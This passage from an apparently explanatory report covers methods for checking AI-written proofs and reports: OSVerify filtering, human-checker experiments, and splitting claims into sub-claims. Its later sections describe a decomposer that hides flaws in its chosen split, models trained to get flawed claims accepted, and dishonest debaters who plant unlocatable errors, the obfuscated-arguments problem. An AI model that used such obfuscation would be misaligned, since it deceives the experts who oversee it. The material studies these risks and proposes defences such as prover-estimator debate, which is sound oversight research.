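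OSVerify uses more computation than a single round of votes, so Nie and colleagues also compared the methods at equal computing budgets. With about 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per Putnam100 solution, voting rejected 41.4 per cent of the invalid solutions, OSVerify 86.2 per cent, and the version with the trained validator 94.8 per cent. The last two figures are higher than those in the table partly because the researchers used the test data to choose the best depth and number of votes for each budget. Adding votes didn't help the voting method, which did slightly worse on Putnam100 with 64 votes than with 16.

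The second stage also improved other ways of finding errors. On Hard2Verify, under the same 5 per cent limit, adding it to a debate between several model instances raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 78.8 to 84.6 per cent. Adding it to a method that rewrites proofs as self-contained blocks raised the share from 89.6 to 94.4 per cent.

All these percentages come from small test sets. With 35 valid solutions, a 5 per cent limit allows only one false rejection, so a single wrong label could change the result. Nie and colleagues rechecked Hard2Verify and found that 5 of the 42 solutions labelled valid were invalid, including the one about rectangles.

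They also used weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the model checking them. OSVerify's advantage over voting may shrink with better models. On Hard2Verify, voting with GPT-5 mini rejected 82.9 per cent of invalid solutions, and OSVerify raised this to 85.7. On the other two sets, though, OSVerify gained 17 to 25 points with GPT-5 mini.

The study counted reviews but did not time them. The invalid solutions that get past a filter may have the subtlest errors and so take an expert longest to judge. A 46 per cent cut in reviews of invalid solutions could therefore save much less than 46 per cent of the time spent on them.

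### Eleven preprints with real errors and sound conclusions

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. Liu (2026) says in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OSVerify used GPT-6 Astra here. Liu is one of OSVerify's creators, so this account is not independent. The system found non-trivial mistakes in all 11 preprints. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them.

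However, the main conclusions of all 11 papers held up after revision. If the claim to check was the main result, rejecting each paper over its confirmed error would have produced 11 false rejections. For work like this, it makes more sense to send the error to the author or the expert than to discard the paper. The study doesn't report how many false alarms OSVerify raised or how long the experts took to confirm the real errors.

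### How much a filter saves

The benefit of a filter depends on how rare valid work is. Let p be the share of candidates that are valid, R the share of invalid candidates that the filter rejects, and F the share of valid candidates that it rejects. Nie and colleagues show that the average number of reviews for each valid candidate that gets through is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F))

The 1 is the review of the valid candidate itself, and the fraction counts the invalid ones that the expert also has to read.

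Take 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are valid, and use the FirstProof-Eval results with 5 per cent false rejection. Voting passes 609 invalid candidates and OSVerify passes 399. Both pass 47 or 48 valid ones. That makes 13.8 reviews per valid solution with voting and 9.4 with OSVerify. Other shares give different savings:

| Share of candidates that are valid | No filter | Voting | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
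| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 20.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| 1% | 100.0 | 67.8 | 44.8 |

If half the candidates are valid, OSVerify saves about a quarter of a review per valid solution compared with voting. If 1 per cent are valid, it saves 23 reviews per valid solution. Valid work can be that rare in practice. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system and then human experts went through 700 Erdős conjectures that a database listed as open. The project addressed 13 of them, and 8 of those already had solutions in the literature.

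In the same example, OSVerify would pass about 446 candidates, but only about one in nine of them is valid, so a pass from this kind of filter can't count as acceptance. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) makes the same point about economic theory, where a claim isn't certified just because a checker failed to break it.

A machine checker may clear routine sub-claims without any expert reading them. Clearing a false one is then the more serious mistake, so the team should limit the share of false sub-claims that the checker clears, even though the expert will then see more false alarms.

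### Setting the threshold in advance

In the main experiments, Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions they used to measure the results. A team filtering new work can't do this because it doesn't know which candidates are valid. It has to choose the threshold beforehand, using held-out cases whose answers it knows.

The researchers tried this on Putnam100. They ran OSVerify on 100 other valid Putnam solutions and sorted the scores. To be 90 per cent confident of keeping false rejections below 5 per cent, they could use only a threshold that rejected at most one of the 100. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the chance of seeing at most one rejection would be 3.7 per cent, but the chance of seeing at most two would be 11.8 per cent, which is more than the 10 per cent that 90 per cent confidence allows. If the limit on false rejections is 10 per cent instead of 5, the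 same reasoning allows up to five rejections.

Under the resulting threshold, an error counted as substantial only if all 16 votes agreed. On the test set, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions (78 per cent) and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting had no threshold strict enough to meet the limit, so it rejected nothing. With a 10 per cent limit, OSVerify rejected 47 invalid and 3 valid solutions, while voting rejected 17 invalid and 1 valid. At least on Putnam problems, OSVerify's advantage therefore doesn't depend on choosing the threshold with the test data.

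A stricter guarantee requires more known valid cases. For a 5 per cent limit at 90 per cent confidence, a team needs at least 45, and with only 45 the threshold must pass every one. For a 1 per cent limit at the same confidence, it needs at least 230, which may be hard to collect in a field where valid results are rare.

The guarantee also holds only if new work resembles the held-out cases. In Putnam100, all the valid solutions were official ones, while AI models wrote the invalid ones. A threshold set on polished official solutions might reject too many valid solutions that a model writes in a clumsier style. A team should therefore repeat the procedure when it changes the model that writes the work, the proposer or the instructions for severity.

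A team can also use two thresholds and let the expert decide the cases between them. Shao and colleagues did something similar when labelling proofs for training. Their program gave a proof a low grade if enough confirmed reports supported that grade, and full marks if no report was confirmed. It discarded the unclear cases or sent them to human experts.

### Checking some of the rejected work

Nobody normally looks at rejected candidates, so a filter that starts rejecting good work can go unnoticed. An expert can guard against this by checking a random sample of the rejections. Checking only borderline cases isn't enough, because the two valid Putnam solutions that OSVerify rejected under the 5 per cent limit didn't look borderline. Each had received 16 out of 16 votes for an error that didn't justify rejection.

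When valid work is rare, a small random audit of rejected outputs can miss a high rate of false rejection. In the example with 1,000 candidates, 50 are valid and OSVerify rejects about 550. If an expert checks 50 of the rejected candidates and finds no valid solution, nearly 6 per cent of the rejected candidates could still be valid (at 95 per cent confidence). That would be about 32 of the 50 valid solutions. An audit of this size can reveal a badly failing filter, but it can't show that the filter rejects less than 5 per cent of valid solutions. To check that, the team can mix known valid solutions into the candidates and count how many the filter rejects.

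The expert doesn't always need to read the whole solution. OSVerify rejects a solution because of at least one specific proposed error, so she can check the highest-scoring error in context. If that error is real and fatal, the rejection was right. Otherwise, she can return the solution to those awaiting review, though she still doesn't know whether it is valid. The time saved depends on how long it takes to judge one proposed error, and experience with computer code suggests that this varies a lot.

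### The cost of false alarms in code review

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI reviewer that comments on programmers' changes at OpenAI. They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost, and write its value as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

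Suppose a real bug would take 60 minutes to fix later, a programmer needs 10 minutes to check a comment reporting one, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. Showing a comment with an 80 per cent chance of being right saves 34 minutes on average. With a 20 per cent chance, it wastes 14 minutes on average, and the break-even point is 37.5 per cent. A comment about a typo that would save two minutes isn't worth showing even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes longer than that.

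Trębacz and colleagues accepted missing some real bugs to reduce false alarms, because programmers tend to ignore or bypass a noisy tool. They find an over-sensitive checker acceptable during training, since no person has to read its output. The same model may therefore need different thresholds for training and for human review.

At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. For changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, the figure was 46 per cent. These rates don't measure how many comments were correct, because a programmer may agree with a comment but decide the problem isn't worth fixing, or may change code that was fine.

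Even the author of a piece of code can have trouble telling whether a comment on it is right. Trębacz said in her talk that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found out only after an hour of close study that it was right. OpenAI had hired experienced software engineers to judge comments on other people's code, and she described that task as very hard. Checking ten proposed errors could still take an expert a whole day, even if the system quotes the passage for each one.

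A different risk with a reviewer that rarely comments is that people will take a lack of comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz and colleagues consider this over-reliance serious, although they report that fewer changes have needed bug fixes afterwards.

### Dividing sub-claims among specialists

A filter reduces how much experts have to read, but someone still has to decide which expert reads what. In the warehouse report, a logistics manager can judge the haulage estimate, and someone who handles pay can judge the wages. Items that link two fields need either a reader who understands both or two specialists who discuss them together.

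Specialists can give useful answers even when none of them can judge the complete output. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the example of a cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease but can say that it isn't a heart condition. They use such answers to estimate how often an AI system is right on multiple-choice questions.

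Each answer option has its own specialist. For each question, a program picks one of the specialists at random and asks whether her option is the correct answer. If she says no, the program notes whether the AI system had avoided that option. Let K be the number of options and q the share of these cases in which the system avoided the excluded option. A wrong answer matches the excluded option with probability 1/(K − 1), so the system's accuracy is

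A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the excluded option 90 per cent of the time is right only 70 per cent of the time.

A "no" gives less information than the correct answer, so the estimate needs more of them. With K options and a system of accuracy A, it needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many to be as precise as an estimate from ordinary answers. That is about 4 times as many for four options and 70 per cent accuracy, but 71 times as many for 16 options and 20 per cent accuracy. The method works best when there are few options and the system is usually right.

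No specialists took part in the experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the "no" answers from questions whose correct answers they knew, so the answers contained no human mistakes. On a set of medical abstracts, combining the "no" answers with ordinary answers reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.96 to 0.73 percentage points.

The method measures a system's accuracy and doesn't split its outputs into sub-claims. The formula also depends on choosing the specialist at random. A team that sends every item to the person who knows most about it will probably get better verdicts, but it can't use them in the formula. It could send most items to the best-qualified person and set aside a random sample to measure accuracy.

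An answer like the cardiologist's could still help with sub-claims. Besides judging the items in her field, each specialist could read the main claim and say whether anything she knows would make it false. Her approval would cover only her own field, so the company could still miss the warehouse's lack of a cold room if it didn't ask anyone who knows about cold storage.

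## What experiments with human checkers have found

Most of the accuracy figures for splitting come from machine checkers. Fewer experiments have used human checkers, and most of those recruited freelancers or members of the public instead of experts.

### Judges who saw one step of an argument

In 2020, Ought tested whether people could tell true claims from false ones when each person saw only one step of the argument. One person read a whole film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and argued for the claim with sub-claims and quotations. Another person who had read the review added quotations against the claim.

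Some judges saw one sub-claim with its quotations and rated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its sub-claims and rated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the sub-claims were, to test whether the sub-claims were sufficient to support it. Each step got about seven ratings, and the main claim passed only if every step passed.

Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. Seeing the steps helped, but how much depended on how Ought combined the ratings. The most favourable method took almost the lowest rating for each step and passed the step if that rating was above 23 per cent. With this method, 1 of 25 false claims passed, but 14 of 24 true claims failed, for an accuracy of 69 per cent. Using the middle rating and a cut-off of 75 per cent gave an accuracy of 55 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim.

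Ought picked the favourable method after seeing the results, so 69 per cent is probably too optimistic for new claims. The underlying problem was that judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and the average rating was above 50 per cent even for most false claims.

To study the mistakes, Ought used a more moderate method, under which nine false claims passed. In eight of these, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its sub-claims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. No sub-claim linked his excitement to the politics, and he was in fact praising the film's artistic treatment of history. The person arguing against the claim could only quote the review, so they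 had no way to point out this gap.

This is direct evidence that people can fail to notice that a list is insufficient, even when asked whether it is sufficient. But it doesn't show whether splitting is better or worse than checking the whole output, because no group of judges read the complete reviews. Ought also didn't report how long the checks took.

### A decomposer trained on how quickly people work

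The closest known test of a decomposer trained to help people used computer code. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 30 programmers repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. Eleven were experts, including six medallists in national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium-level problems but rarely hard ones. The 30 programmers worked a total of 177 hours.

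The decomposer rewrites a program as several smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask, while keeping the program's behaviour the same. Wen and colleagues wanted it to learn from how people actually work, so they defined the "assistive value" of a decomposition as

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(t) dt

Here eval(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after a person has worked on it for t minutes, and T is the time limit. Suppose the limit is 60 minutes, and two versions of a program both pass 40 per cent of the tests at the start. If a programmer fully repairs version A after 20 minutes, its value is 20 × 0.4 + 40 × 1 = 48. If version B takes 50 minutes, its value is 50 × 0.4 + 10 × 1 = 30. A decomposition therefore scores well if people can repair it quickly.

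The researchers measured this value for various decompositions and asked the programmers what had helped or hindered them. They then chose just five pairs of better and worse decompositions from the results and put them in GPT-4's prompt as examples. GPT-4 used these to criticise a new decomposition, rewrite it and choose the best version.

| Programmers | Programs fully repaired without splitting | With the trained decomposer |
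|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |

With the trained decomposer's help, non-experts needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to get programs to pass 68 per cent of the tests on average, and experts worked 2.4 times as fast. Non-experts who used it did about as well as experts without it. The decomposer also beat both GPT-4 with an ordinary splitting prompt and a simple rule that turned every loop and condition into its own function.

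Splitting made little difference on easy problems, which non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes. The large gains were on problems that took them more than 40 minutes. This fits the advice to leave an item whole if the checker can already handle it.

A good list can make an omission visible. In one example, a problem about piles, the decomposer wrote separate functions for two special cases, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing. Ought's judges had overlooked similar gaps, though the two tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

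When people compared two decompositions without trying to repair either, they correctly predicted which would help them more 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, after seeing the examples, was right 78.1 per cent of the time. Asking experts which list of sub-claims looks more helpful is therefore a poor substitute for timing the experts.

These are the best results for splitting with human checkers, but they don't transfer easily to reports and proofs. Every program in the test was faulty, so nobody could wrongly reject a correct one. A computer could run the original and the split program on the same tests to confirm that they behaved alike, but there is no such test for a list of sub-claims. Wen and colleagues also didn't test the subtle errors that people tend to overlook. Their models are several generations old, and the errors in a current model's code may be harder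 to isolate in one function.

### Claims and evidence beside AI text

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Without AI help, the participants checked about 25 sentences an hour, and 75.1 per cent of their verdicts were right.

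The researchers also built a machine checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, quotes the useful passages and gives a verdict. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence.

On the 280 sentences where no more than 62 per cent of runs agreed, the machine was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Giving people these 280 sentences and leaving the rest to the machine raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, although people judged only about one sentence in seven.

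Jain and colleagues then tested ten ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Showing only the search results and quoted passages raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent, helping when the machine was right and doing no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the machine's explanation, verdict and confidence, they followed its verdict too often.

As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that included the machine's opinion made them less accurate. A one-afternoon trial could therefore overstate how much an experienced reviewer would benefit.

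The ten versions differed in how much of the machine's output people saw. The experiment did not compare split sentences with whole ones, and people still gave one verdict per sentence. The results support showing evidence beside each item, but they don't isolate the effect of splitting.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing experts with lists of sub-claims. Its 26 participants were researchers who questioned a language model about scientific papers and then edited text it had written. They did one task with ordinary citations and another with the PaperTrail tool, which splits both the answers and the papers into claims and evidence. The tool marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support, and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out.

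The researchers trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they didn't edit its text significantly more. They liked the idea of a detailed breakdown but found the screen cluttered, and they had limited time. With only 26 people, the study could have missed a modest change in behaviour. It also measured reliance by how much of the text people changed, which doesn't show whether the changes were correct. Still, the result suggests that experts can see a list of doubtful claims, trust the model less, and leave the claims in anyway.

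Small changes in layout can save some time. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people looked for the faulty step in a model's reasoning. With an interactive display that let them move through the steps, they found it 85.2 per cent of the time and took 57.9 seconds per question, compared with 66.1 per cent and 64.7 seconds when they read ordinary text. The improvement in both accuracy and speed is encouraging, but the reasoning was short and already came in steps.

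*HoT* (2025) tested highlighting the facts in a question that each part of the answer relies on. With the highlights, people spent nearly 25 per cent less time checking answers to arithmetic and reading questions, averaged over right and wrong answers. Saving time is only useful if people still catch the wrong answers, and experiments with AI explanations show why researchers need to measure that separately.

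### When the help is convincing but wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Half of the claims were true. One group saw only the claim, a second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw the claim with a short explanation that ChatGPT generated from the same passages. A fourth group saw arguments for both sides, and a fifth saw the passages and the explanation together.

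Workers took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 with the passages. Overall accuracy was almost the same, but this average hid a large difference:

| What workers saw | All claims | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

The last two columns divide the claims by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict, even for workers who never saw the explanation. When the explanation was wrong, workers who read it did worse than they would have by guessing. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they didn't seem to notice that anything was wrong.

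ChatGPT's explanations were right 78 per cent of the time. Given the accuracies in the table, people do better with explanations than with passages if more than about 70 per cent of the explanations are right. A current model would easily exceed 70 per cent on claims like these. But if people still followed wrong explanations as often, they would accept about two thirds of the model's remaining mistakes, and those could be the ones that most need a human check.

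Showing people arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance, and so did showing them the passages together with the explanation, but neither made them more accurate than the passages alone. This suggests that an expert checking a sub-claim should see the relevant page of the report before any summary of what it proves, even though the page will take longer to read.

Spending more time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) paid 106 UK freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

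Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check that particular answer. Like the items on a decomposer's list, each question pointed to something that could show whether the answer was right. The questions didn't help. Freelancers who had them were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the others. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, so people who accepted all its answers would have done just as well. At 20 minutes a question, the research took roughly 1,700 hours.

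Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence grew less in those cases, so the research gave them some useful information. But when they found no contradicting evidence, many took this as a sign that GPT-4 was right. One explained that nothing "specifically disputed" its answer.

The lists of research questions were part of the problem, because a freelancer could work carefully through most of a list without reaching a useful question. Specialists reviewed the questions for the 12 answers that GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought that only 39 per cent were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55 per cent.

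Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Anthropic's 2022 experiments, in which people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. On factual questions, people who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who didn't. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy works only if the model is usually right on the questions people can't answer themselves.

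All these participants lacked the knowledge to judge the answers on their own. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that experts might be less susceptible. An expert in evidence law could spot a bad research question at once, but she would also need the list less.

### Less effort, and errors that people let through

People can also trust an AI system too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, last revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned more money for accurate answers.

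The checkers took 46.8 seconds per statement on average. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when GPT-4o rated it certain to be true than when it gave a 50 per cent chance. When GPT-4o's estimate was fairly high or low, they would have been right more often if they had followed it, but they relied too heavily on their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16 per cent were false.

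Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, then tested them on new participants in 2024.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without GPT-4o's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% |

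Dividing the statements between GPT-4o and people gave the best results. When GPT-4o decided the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its estimates for the rest made no significant difference. As in the study by Jain and colleagues, choosing the right items for people seems more useful than showing them the model's estimates.

However, Agarwal and colleagues had thousands of statements with known answers, which let them check how often GPT-4o was right at each level of confidence. A team reviewing new research may have few comparable cases. The statements were also easy by current standards. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-4o, even the best division of labour would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone.

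People can make a different kind of mistake when they judge a complete text. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined human labels of summaries in four existing datasets. A summary was supposed to fail if any sentence was unsupported by the source, but the researchers suspected that people had passed summaries that were mostly right.

The researchers had five language models judge each sentence separately. In two datasets, the human labels matched the average of these judgments better than they matched the strict rule for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. The researchers then checked by hand 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and found that 61 were unsupported.

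A similar analysis of sub-claims suggested that people also pass sentences that contain an unsupported part. This is some of the best evidence for asking people to judge items separately, since a reviewer who must judge each part can't pass a bad one because the other nine are good. The evidence is indirect, though. Language models did most of the detailed judging, and the labels don't show whether people missed the errors or noticed them and thought them too minor to matter. Nobody measured whether separate verdicts would have taken longer.

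### A trial of several decomposers with timed experts

There seems to be no published study that times experts while they check claims with lists from several decomposers. Wen and colleagues timed experts, but gave them one decomposition at a time. Nie and colleagues counted how many expert reviews OSVerify would save, but did not time any. The theoretical comparison of small checks with a complete one used invented figures for human reliability. It is therefore unknown whether an ensemble of decomposers saves expert time.

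A trial could answer this by having experts check AI-written reports in their own field under four conditions:

1. The complete report, without any list.
2. The report and a list of sub-claims from one decomposer.
3. The report and the combined list from three different decomposers.
4. The report and an equally long list from one decomposer.

Comparing the last two conditions would show whether the variety of decomposers matters or a longer list is just as good. Each expert would work under all four conditions but never see the same report twice. She could open the full report at any time, and timing would continue until she reached a verdict on the main claim.

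About half the reports should contain a serious error and the rest should be sound, so that the trial measures both false acceptance and false rejection. The errors should be natural, not planted, and some should be omissions. A separate panel with plenty of time would need to establish the right verdicts beforehand. One ordinary check of each whole report isn't enough, because the people in *Averaging Bias* often passed faulty summaries.

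The experts could also record a provisional verdict every five minutes. The researchers could then plot accuracy against time, much as Wen and colleagues did for code, and see whether a list helps experts reach the same accuracy sooner or better accuracy in the same time. The lists should include evidence but no machine verdicts, at least in the main comparison. The trial should run for several weeks, since the help that Jain and colleagues tested became less useful with practice.

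Such a trial would take a lot of expert time. Suppose experts wrongly accept 20 per cent of faulty reports when they read them in full, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 10 per cent. The trial would need about 200 reviews of faulty reports in each condition, assuming the reviews are independent. With four conditions and as many sound reports as faulty ones, that makes 1,600 reviews, which at 45 minutes each would take 1,200 hours, nearly seven times as long as the programming study.

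A smaller trial could probably detect a large difference in time, but it couldn't rule out that experts were faster because they missed more errors. A company that already pays experts to review AI reports could spread the cost by running the trial as part of its normal work. It would randomly assign each incoming report to one of the four conditions and have a panel recheck a random sample of accepted and rejected reports.

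## Claims that resist splitting and decomposers that mislead

A list of sub-claims can fail an expert in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. The claim may depend on the whole output, so that no list captures it. The decomposer may make an honest mistake, such as forgetting the cold room. Or it may choose a split that hides a flaw, for example by sending the two warehouse costs to different experts so that nobody notices only one cost includes sales tax.

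Extra decomposers and tests with known errors help more against honest mistakes, which occur regardless of who is checking, than against a decomposer that hides flaws. Such a decomposer can put flaws wherever the checks are weakest. Even without intending to deceive anyone, a model can learn to split flawed claims in ways that get them accepted if training rewards it each time someone accepts its claims.

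### When the claim is about the whole

Suppose an AI system designs a hospital ward. Every room has the required floor area, the doors are wide enough for a bed and the cost is within budget, but the nurses can't see most of the patients from their station because of how the rooms are arranged. Similarly, a literature review can describe ten studies correctly and still be one-sided if it includes only the strongest studies on one side and the weakest on the other.

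Sometimes a person can turn such a property into an item, such as "A nurse at the station can see at least 20 of the 24 beds", which is easy to check on the plan. But someone had to look at the whole plan to think of that item, and no list of items fully replaces the judgment that a review is balanced.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that people can split problems well in general. He accepts that assembly lines work, and so do competitive markets in interchangeable goods. But a safety strategy built on splitting has to split every problem that comes up, and then every piece, so one piece that people can't split is enough to make it fail. The fact that a hundred employees achieve more in a month than one does would count against him only if none of them took on a large piece of the work. Wentworth thinks anyone who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people knows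 how badly work goes under that restriction. He is more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world.

He also describes how errors could spread even if everyone means well. Suppose a worker far down the chain ignores her question and instead reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, each level passes it on. A very large organisation produces many such messages, and the most persuasive ones reach the top, whether or not they are true.

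Defenders of splitting reply that companies are a poor model. Economists trace much of the waste in companies to people wanting different things, whereas copies of one person or model would share a goal. Wentworth answers that he has seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who did want the same thing. Defenders also reply that subordinates in a bureaucracy carry out orders, while the person who asks the sub-questions weighs the answers and judges for themselves. They add that they mainly need to split questions about how good an AI system's proposed action is into manageable parts.

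Saving an expert's time requires even less, because she can read a piece whole if it doesn't split. This takes longer but doesn't lead to a wrong verdict, as long as someone notices that the piece doesn't split. Wentworth's criticism therefore limits how often splitting will save time, and it is strongest for designs and judgments of balance. For these, it is probably best to keep the overall judgment as one item, give the expert time to read the complete output, and split off only the facts she would otherwise have to look up.

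### Errors that nobody can find

One way to expose a misleading split is to let a second model attack it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue about an answer and a person judges who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has written a large code change. A second model objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, the second disputes what one library function does, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle this by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

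This works only if the opponent can find the flaw. Suppose a model claims that 91 is prime and splits this into three sub-claims: 91 has no factor from 2 to 4, none from 5 to 7, and none from 8 to 10. Together these would prove the claim, because every composite number below 100 has a factor from 2 to 10. But the second sub-claim is false, since 91 is 7 × 13.

You can also show that 91 isn't prime without finding a factor. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 7 and 13.

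The factors of 91 are easy to find, but nobody knows a fast way to factor a 600-digit product of two large random primes. A more refined version of the remainder test can still show quickly that such a number isn't prime. The dishonest model can divide the possible factors into 20 ranges and say that each contains none. Its opponent knows that at least one of the 20 items is false but can't tell which. If it picks a range at random, the dishonest model splits that range into 20 more. After three levels, the opponent has picked one of 8,000 ranges, and that range is unlikely to contain a factor.

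If the judge demands that the opponent point to the error, the false claim wins. But if she accepts "there is an error somewhere", a dishonest opponent can defeat any long and correct argument by making the same assertion.

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They had tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, and had fixed several other weaknesses in the rules. According to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of their post, dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and the researchers had no fix. The debaters came up with such arguments without being asked, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that training could lead models to do the same.

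Adding decomposers doesn't solve the problem. Ten more could divide the possible factors into ten other sets of ranges, but every set would still contain a false item that nobody can identify. In the earlier formula for missed errors, this error belongs to h, the share that no number of decomposers reduces. A decomposer that ignores the argument and tests the claim directly, as the remainder test does, would help, but market forecasts and safety assessments usually have no such test.

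The judge could instead demand an argument so detailed that a person can check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this often fails because the version a person can judge may be far too long for the AI system to write out, even if the version another AI system can judge is short. Debate was supposed to avoid this problem by exploring only one path through the long version.

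### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent no longer has to find the error. One model, the prover, makes the claim and splits it into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true.

1. The prover says whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives its own probability.
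2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. A program uses these probabilities to draw a random set of true-or-false answers and applies the combination rule to them. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
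4. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the two models repeat steps 2 and 3 for that sub-claim.
5. At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining sub-claim. The prover gains or loses points according to how far the estimator was off and whether the prover named the right direction.

The points at stake grow at each level, so the estimator can't profit by lying early and correcting itself later.

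Suppose a hidden error makes exactly one of 20 sub-claims false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator can assign each sub-claim a 95 per cent chance of being true and also assign certainty to exactly one being false. The estimator then treats the main claim as certainly false, although each sub-claim is probably true. The prover can gain many points only by finding a sub-claim for which 95 per cent is badly wrong. If it picks one at random, that sub-claim is almost certainly true, and the estimate was off by only 5 percentage points. If the prover hides the error again at the next level, the estimate is off by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

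Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on the prover's average score, where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. An honest prover that can answer every sub-claim scores at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, some estimator that needs only moderately more computing power limits the score to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of claims the prover gets right. The prover therefore does best by being right. With ρ at 4 and three levels, a perfect prover averages at least 0.0039, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time averages at most about 0.0031. Training would need many debates to detect such a small difference.

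The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many claims, so an individual false claim can still win. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, which nobody has. It therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but training would still have to find it. The bound on the estimator's size also grows about eightfold for each extra sub-claim per level, so the guarantee is practical only for short lists of sub-claims.

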